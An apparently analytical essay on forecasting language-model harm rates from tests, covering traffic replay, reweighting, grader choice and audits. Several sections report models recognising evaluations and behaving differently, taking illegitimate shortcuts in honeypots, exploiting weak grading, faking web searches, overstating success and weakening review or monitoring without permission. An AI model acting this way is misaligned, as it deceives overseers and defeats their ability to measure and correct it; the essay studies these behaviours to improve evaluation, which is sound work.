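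Forecasting the direction of a change is easier. Over three releases, 13 rates in the categories covered by the curated set (Challenging Prompts) changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right in 12 cases (92%), including all 7 (54%) that Challenging Prompts got right.

Part of this gap comes from counting ties as misses. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where no model failed on any prompt and the scores therefore tied. Without those cases, replay is correct in 9 of 10 comparisons and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, replay is correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

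These figures don't test reweighting, since the researchers used the curated scores unweighted. But reweighting probably would not have corrected the estimates from this set, because its curators selected prompts by outcome.

### Prompt shift and the test environment

A replay forecast can be wrong because the prompts have changed since the old model's traffic, or because the simulation differs from the real product. The researchers separated these errors with an extra run, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own traffic. Write r(5.4→5.2) for its misbehaviour rate on prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, r(5.4→5.4) for its rate on prefixes from its own, and r(5.4) for its actual rate in production. Then

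r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side is the forecast error. Only the prefixes change in the first bracket, which therefore measures prompt shift, and only the environment changes in the second. The two can cancel. For example, if prompt shift doubles the rate and the simulation halves it, the forecast is exactly right.

For the worst forecasts, differences between the simulated and production environments mattered more than prompt shift. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The largest actual error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replay forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the production rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Prompt shift can explain a factor of at most 2.5,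 so the simulation must have been off by a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the production system, which they say they have since fixed.

A mismatch between the test and deployment environments breaks exchangeability, so no weights can correct it. An outside evaluator who tests a model through an API, without ChatGPT's system prompt, search tool or filters, could easily introduce such a mismatch even while matching every usage average.

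The problem is harder for agents, whose behaviour depends on files and network services that change between the original session and the test. Using about 120,000 internal coding sessions, the researchers had one language model simulate the tools' responses and a second model judge which session was real. With a basic simulation, the second model picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the first model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. Outside evaluators would usually have none of these resources.

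OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a better simulation for ordinary chat. When GPT-5.5 answered prefixes from its own traffic, the median error for disallowed content was a factor of 1.2, mostly consistent with sampling noise. To forecast changes, OpenAI now compares simulations of the new and old models, so that distortions common to both largely cancel. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this comparison forecast two statistically significant changes, a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and a fall in disallowed mental health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold without correcting for multiple comparisons, which allows an average of up to one false alarm per ten categories tested.

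### Why a curated set is a harder case

The factor of 2.5 may understate how much the choice of prompts matters, because it comes from comparing ChatGPT traffic from December 2025 and January 2026 with ChatGPT traffic from two weeks in March. Both are random samples from the same product, passed through the same filters. Going from a curated set to real traffic is a much larger change. In the invented example from the first section, prompts without jailbreak wording needed about 150 times the weight of prompts with it. The replay results don't show that weighting would reduce an error of that size to a factor of 2.5.

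The prefixes also contain far more information than usage averages. Each is a complete conversation, with its exact wording and combination of topic, language and tone. An evaluator who matched ten averages from the same traffic would lose almost all of that detail.

The median category varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than it did between one model and the next, but the most variable categories varied more between models. The researchers take this as a reason to use the most recent traffic rather than older averages, though they caution that OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during those weeks. They also warn that their results are not evidence of robustness when a new model can do something its predecessor could not, because users would then send prompts that no earlier traffic contains.

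### Public conversations in place of logs

An outside evaluator without access to production logs can replay WildChat conversations instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tested this with 100,000 random WildChat conversations for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The mean error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replaying recent production logs. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

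This is a good result, given that the conversations were two to three years out of date. Sheahan and Carroll note that about 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user turns and 3% were a single greeting. In their version of the test, with five models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in the replayed conversations at a rate similar to that in deployment, although the behaviour was new to that model.

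The forecasts were worst for six categories involving tools and long tasks, which WildChat largely lacks. Sheahan and Carroll report that raw errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for other categories. A few near-zero forecasts can inflate such a ratio, and the mean error over all misalignment categories, including these six, was only 3.6. Outsiders usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, which some graders relied on. Hiding it raised the mean error for GPT-5-series misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

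The WildChat sample was random and unweighted, so the study doesn't show whether weighting it to match current usage averages would bring the forecasts closer to production rates. OpenAI could test this by calculating the weights and comparing the weighted and unweighted errors. This would take little work, because OpenAI already has the production rates and a grade for each replayed conversation, and it can compute the averages from recent logs.

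Balancing might help with conversation length and topic, which have probably changed since 2024 and which a developer can easily summarise. It cannot add long sessions with tools if the sample contains none. Replay of recent logs still had a mean error of 1.75, much of it from the test environment, so even if weighting made WildChat equivalent to those logs, the error would probably be about the same size.

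Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. A harm with a rate of 10 per 100,000 appears about ten times in 100,000 conversations, which gives a relative standard error of 32%. If weighting cut the effective sample size to 30,000, the estimate would be about as precise as one based on three cases, with a relative standard error of 58%. For a rare harm, this loss of precision could outweigh the benefit of weighting unless the usage averages corrected a large bias.

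Still, WildChat looks like a better starting point for entropy balancing than a red-team set. Real users wrote its prompts for their own purposes, and the unweighted harm rate on them is typically within a factor of two or three of the production rate, so the weights would have much less to correct.

### Rare harms and missing traffic

Forecasts for the rarest categories are based on very few cases. The extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 corresponds to two or three flagged replies in about 200,000 conversations, so chance alone could have changed it by a factor of two or three. In their audit for new misbehaviour, the researchers assume that they would recognise any behaviour appearing at least ten times among the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. A behaviour with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.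 If there are up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing any is at most 5%. The weak point is the assumption that the audit never overlooks a behaviour seen ten times, since its only known success is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

For rarer failures, the researchers suggest sampling more heavily from conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias. These are the best conditions for reweighting, because the developer knows the probability of sampling each conversation and can weight by its inverse. Entropy balancing is a way to estimate such weights when nobody recorded the probabilities, or when there were none because people wrote the prompts by hand.

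Besides the exclusions described in the first section, the study leaves out conversations with file attachments and all models outside the GPT-5 Thinking series. The researchers checked their forecasts against production traffic with the same filters, so the forecasts' accuracy on the excluded conversations is unknown. If those conversations made up half of all use and had three times the harm rate, the overall rate would be twice the measured one. Users who choose temporary chats for sensitive questions would raise the harm rate among the excluded conversations.

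The same graders labelled both the forecasts and the production replies. A grader that wrongly flags certain harmless replies will tend to do so in both, and the forecast will still look accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives an example of such wrong flags from the Challenging Prompts, where a drop in GPT-5.5's score on hate came from requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's policies allow.

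Changes in how harm is measured can shift estimated harm rates by more than the forecasting errors. In April 2026 OpenAI forecast that about 56 in 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break its harassment policy. In July it forecast 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but found no significant difference in harassment between simulations of the two models. Most of the sixfold drop therefore probably came from changes to the simulation and grading. OpenAI says those changes were too large for it to fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against production.

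## Experiments on whether models behave the same in tests and in use

OpenAI could check its forecasts against its production logs. An outside evaluator has to assume exchangeability, meaning that the model fails at the same rate in tests and in use on prompts with the same measured features. Reweighting changes only the mix of those features, so any difference between the two rates stays in the estimate even with perfect balance and full coverage.

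### The bias that weights leave behind

As before, h(x) is the harm rate among evaluation prompts with features x. Write h*(x) for the rate among deployment prompts with the same features. The harm rate in traffic is then

μ* = Σ f*(x) h*(x).

Suppose the weights equal the true density ratio. The estimate converges to

E[w(X)Y] = Σ f(x) w(x) h(x) = Σ f*(x) h(x),

and subtracting μ* gives

bias = Σ f*(x) {h(x) − h*(x)} = E*[h(X) − h*(X)].

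The bias is therefore the average difference in harm rate between test and use, weighted by each kind of prompt's share of traffic. Wrong weights add a second error, which may partly cancel the first.

In the first section's invented example, 1% of traffic has jailbreak wording, the measured harm rates are 10% with it and 0.2% without, and the estimate is 0.3%. If users' jailbreaks succeed only 2% of the time, the bias is 1% × 8 points, or 0.08 percentage points. If the jailbreak rate is right but users' ordinary prompts lead to harm 0.1% of the time instead of 0.2%, the bias is 99% × 0.1 points, or about 0.1 percentage points. A twofold difference among ordinary prompts thus adds slightly more bias than a fivefold difference among jailbreaks. It would also be very hard to detect, because 400 ordinary evaluation items would produce fewer than one failure on average at either rate.

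Reweighting can make this bias worse. Suppose tests overstate harm by 2 points in one cell and understate it by 2 points in another. If each cell holds half the evaluation set, the errors cancel in the raw score. If the first cell holds 90% of traffic, an estimate with the correct weights overstates harm by 1.6 points.

### Whether models can tell a test from real use

A model might respond differently to a prompt because it recognises that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used separate calls to GPT-5.2 to measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in transcripts from GPT-5.2. One call classified each finished transcript as real traffic or an evaluation. Another checked the model's private reasoning for explicit statements that it was being evaluated. A third checked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about the oversight process.

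| Measure | Traditional evaluations | Production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classes the transcript as an evaluation | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Explicit reasoning about being evaluated (alignment evaluations only) | 1.20–26.80% | 0.018% |

When GPT-5.2 answered replayed conversations from its own traffic, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of production.

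The detector seems to have relied largely on obvious formatting, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of its false alarms in production came from users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments. The reliance on formatting suggests that an evaluator could remove some of the cues with little effort.

The traditional evaluations in this comparison covered scheming, reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring), coding, mathematics and question answering. None consisted simply of harmful requests, which an outside evaluator would most likely reweight. A blunt request for dangerous instructions might look less like a test than an exam question does. OpenAI says that many of its traditional evaluations draw on production traffic and don't have this problem.

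Reweighting an evaluation set to match the share of production traffic that looks like a test can sharply reduce the effective sample size. If a detector flags 98.9% of the evaluation set and 5.38% of production traffic as tests, the unflagged 1.1% of evaluation items would need about 95% of the weight. A set of 1,000 items would then have an effective sample size of about 12. If the detector flags every evaluation item, no weights can match the production share.

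### Recognition without a change in behaviour

Evaluation awareness biases the estimate only if it changes what the model does. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether a model recognises that it is in a test from whether it behaves as it would in deployment. A model can recognise every test and still act normally. Behaviour can also differ between test and deployment when the model does not recognise the test. In the framework's example, a model designs a company's security infrastructure in a test so realistic that it believes the job is real, but it is later deployed in a different setting, where it acts differently. Making the test more convincing would not correct that mismatch.

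Developers publish more about evaluation awareness than about its effects. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of automated audit transcripts, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier Anthropic models were 32% to 36%. As cheema points out, the card gives little or no indication of the direction or size of the effect. The bias depends on h(x) − h*(x), which the 43% figure does not measure, so the estimated harm rate could be too high, too low or about right.

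A model's written reasoning also doesn't always show whether it has recognised a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined open-weight models in scenarios designed to tempt them into misbehaviour, and most of the models almost never mentioned a test. If a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour without saying why, monitoring its output will miss the effect. Comparing behaviour directly avoids this problem.

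### The gap between evaluation and production

Hsu and Arnesen studied agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools. In their safety evaluations, an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle during a task and has to decide how to respond. They compared each model's success rate in these evaluations with its success rate in production decisions that test a comparable distinction. All six models did worse in the evaluations, so a failure rate from these tests would probably overstate the rate in use, whether or not it was weighted.

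A modest gap between success rates in tests and in use can mean a large relative error in the estimated harm rate. If a hypothetical agent handled 90% of test situations correctly and 97% of real ones, its failure rate would be 10% in tests and 3% in use, a more than threefold difference.

The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing. To find out whether such ideas affect behaviour, Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect statements of the evaluation's objective moved success rates substantially in opposite directions.

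This experiment is good evidence that a model's beliefs about the purpose of a test can change its score, but weaker evidence that those beliefs explain the whole gap. The production decisions were comparable to the test decisions but not identical, so they may have been easier, and six models are few for a correlation. For reweighting, the cause matters less than the gap itself, because adjusting for features such as topic and length would not remove the gap whether it came from the models' beliefs or from easier decisions.

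### Errors in both directions

Other evidence also suggests tests can overstate harm. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, note that models that detect a test may comply more readily with harmful prompts if there seem to be no real consequences. The kind of test a model thinks it is taking also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, by whether it mentioned a test of ability or a test of safety. Compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when the reasoning mentioned a test of ability. Part of that difference may come from the prompts, since some look more like safety tests than others.

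Tests can also understate harm. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two recent Anthropic models in a coding "honeypot", a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

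The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Peralice's line may have worked by revealing the objective, since it includes what the benchmark measures. That would make the result consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that merely mentioning an evaluation has no significant effect.

If the rate without the added line were the rate in use, an evaluator would have to multiply the score with the line by about 1.1 for Fable 5.1 and 4.9 for Fable 5.2 to correct the bias. A fixed factor learned from one release would therefore have been badly wrong for the next.

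Comparisons between models may also not hold outside tests. Across all of peralice's honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 cheated too on an ordinary coding benchmark task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression is that the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak grading about equally often.

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys possible remedies, including making tests resemble deployment, keeping information about evaluations out of training data, and suppressing awareness inside the model. The first is the most useful for estimating a harm rate because it can also reduce differences unrelated to awareness. Suppression is riskier because the altered model is no longer quite the one users get. Also, if a model complies less when it thinks about a safety test and more when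 it thinks about an ability test, removing both thoughts could raise or lower the estimate.

Tests also need to resemble real use in the length of their tasks. After incidents during internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused that use and built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It says that evaluations should match the distribution and length of real sessions, and that improvement on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. The raw failure rates on these evaluations would still be poor estimates of how often failures happen in real use, because OpenAI selected cases where something had gone wrong.

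### Different wordings inside one cell

Exchangeability can fail even if a model never detects that it is being tested, because users and curators may word the same kind of request differently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found that rewriting a query, without trying to get around safeguards, can change the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. Such a rewrite could leave the topic, language and approximate length unchanged, so an evaluator using only those features would put both versions in the same cell.

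The same work shows how much risk can vary among requests of the same broad type. It uses 313 queries, without jailbreaks, from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave one answer per query by always choosing its most likely next token, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per query, 74.0% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer. The other 26% produced none, so by the rule of three, each has a harm probability below about 3 in 10,000. For Phi-4, another small model, the share of queries with a harmful answer rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

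For example, suppose that within one cell, blunt requests lead to harm 5% of the time and indirect ones 0.05% of the time. If curators write equal numbers of each, the measured harm rate for the cell is about 2.5%. If only 2% of users' requests in the cell are blunt, the rate in use is about 0.15%, so the evaluation overstates it by a factor of about 17.

Sampling many answers to each prompt does not help, because the prompts' wording still comes from the curators. The researchers draw these answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweight them to the original, which needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This works because they can calculate the probability of any answer under both versions. The same method can't reweight prompts to match real use, because nobody can calculate how likely a user is to type a particular prompt.

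An evaluator could have a language model rewrite each item in many styles, which would at least show how much wording matters in each cell. If the rewrites all give similar harm rates, the cell is probably safe to use. If the rates differ a hundredfold, the evaluator needs either a feature that separates the high-rate rewrites from the low-rate ones or examples of what users write, perhaps from a public collection such as WildChat.

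### The grader defines the harm rate

Even identical outputs can have different measured harm rates. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench and had one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4-6, grade them under 12 different prompts. All 12 used the same definition of harm, but they varied in whether the judge assessed individual claims or the whole response and whether it was assigned the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

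The measured harm rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from surface wording. Three prompts with the same structure and the same kind of expert role gave rates of 13.3%, 15.3% and 33.3%. GPT-4.1's rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Zhang's results don't show which prompt is right, because there were no human labels to compare them with.

The disagreement depended heavily on the subject. Harm rates for copyright requests varied by up to 39.6 points, perhaps because people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase is harmful, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. The judge found no harmful responses to harassment requests under any prompt, so that rate did not change. Since copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, weights that reduced it to 1% would remove much of this variation. But copyright could still change the overall rate by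 0.4 points (1% of 39.6), which is more than the entire harm rate in the jailbreak example.

The evaluation and the production check must therefore define harm with the same grader, meaning the same judge model, the same prompt and the same information about each conversation. Suppose an evaluator used the strictest prompt and the developer later checked the estimate against production with the most lenient one. For a model like DeepSeek V3, the estimate could look almost three times too high even if the model behaved identically in both settings and the weights were perfect.

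A grader used on both test and deployment outputs can still misjudge both, and its false alarms matter much more after reweighting. In the jailbreak example, suppose the grader catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | True harm rate | Rate the grader reports |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation set, unweighted | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Evaluation set, weighted to traffic | 0.30% | 1.27% |

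On the curated set, the grader's errors almost cancel, so it looks excellent. But in the weighted estimate, most of the reported harm consists of false alarms on ordinary prompts. Developers and evaluators validating a grader should therefore measure its false alarm rate on ordinary conversations, where even 0.1% would matter.

The same grader may also have different error rates in tests and in use, which would break exchangeability. Zhang cites earlier work in which small changes in a model's output style raised graders' false negative rates by as much as 24 points. If a model gives shorter answers in tests than in use, the grader may miss a different share of the harm in each setting.

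A ranking of models can be more stable than the rates behind it. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI judge assess 15 models' replies to WildChat prompts, then repeated the comparison with a different OpenAI judge, and only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order. But a stable ranking doesn't show that the estimated harm rates are accurate, and two judges from the same company may share the same errors.

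### Auditing a sample of real outputs

The developer can check the estimate most directly by running the evaluator's grader on a random sample of production outputs and reporting the number graded harmful, which doesn't require releasing any conversations. If a reweighted evaluation predicts a harm rate of 0.3%, a sample of 5,000 outputs should contain about 15 harmful ones. If that prediction is correct, the sample would contain 24 or more about 2% of the time. If the real rate were 0.6%, it would contain that many about 89% of the time, so an audit of this size would usually detect a twofold underestimate.

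A grader with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 50 harmless outputs along with the harmful ones, few enough for reviewers to check them all in a day or two. They would have to review the flagged evaluation outputs by the same standard, or the comparison would again mix different definitions of harm. This review would not find harmful outputs that the grader missed.

Testing for rarer harms requires much larger samples. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, the same test takes 150,000 outputs. Sheahan and Carroll note that 100,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour whose true rate is about 0.003%, which is enough to detect the behaviour but not to measure its rate.

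The developer can also audit one cell at a time to see where exchangeability fails. To check the 10% harm rate for jailbreaks, 300 production prompts with jailbreak wording would distinguish 10% from 5% fairly reliably, since about 30 failures would be expected at 10% and 15 at 5%. Ordinary prompts are harder to audit, because distinguishing 0.2% from 0.1% takes more than 10,000 of them. They are also 99% of traffic, so a successful check on jailbreaks alone would leave most of the possible bias unexamined.

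*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) reports an audit by Transluce of about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In sessions from a public dataset called SWE-chat, a language-model judge found severe cases of agents weakening review or monitoring without permission in 1.9% of sessions, and severe cases of overstating success in 1.8%. In Transluce's own coding sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The two groups differ in users, tasks and models, so the comparison doesn't show why the rates differ, but an audit of either group alone would have poorly predicted the rates in the other.

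A developer could also use an audit of the current model to help correct the reweighted estimate for the next model before release. The developer would calculate the difference between the current model's audited harm rate and its reweighted estimate, then adjust the next model's estimate by that difference. This assumes that the gap between test and use stays the same from one model to the next, which the contrast between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 gives reason to doubt. The correction also adds the audit's sampling error to the estimate. With 1,000 outputs and a harm rate of 0.3%, the audit's standard error is 0.17 percentage points, more than half the rate.

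Even without an audit, an outside evaluator can test how sensitive a model is to being tested. One way is to run the same prompts with test-like formatting removed, then with a statement of the evaluation's real objective, then with a false one. Following Hsu and Arnesen, it is better to vary the stated objective than just to announce a test. A large change in behaviour would cast doubt on exchangeability. No change would be only mildly reassuring, because none of these conditions is deployment and the model might recognise all of them as tests.

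The evaluator can then report a range. If the harm rate in use for each kind of prompt is within a factor of k of its tested rate, the weighted average of those rates is also within a factor of k of the estimate. For an estimate of 0.3% and a k of 3, the range is 0.1% to 0.9%, before sampling error. The evaluator must choose k by judgement, and the evidence on rewording suggests that 3 may be too small when prompts are grouped by topic alone. The range also fails for any kind of prompt in which the evaluation found no harm, because multiplying a rate of zero by k still gives zero.
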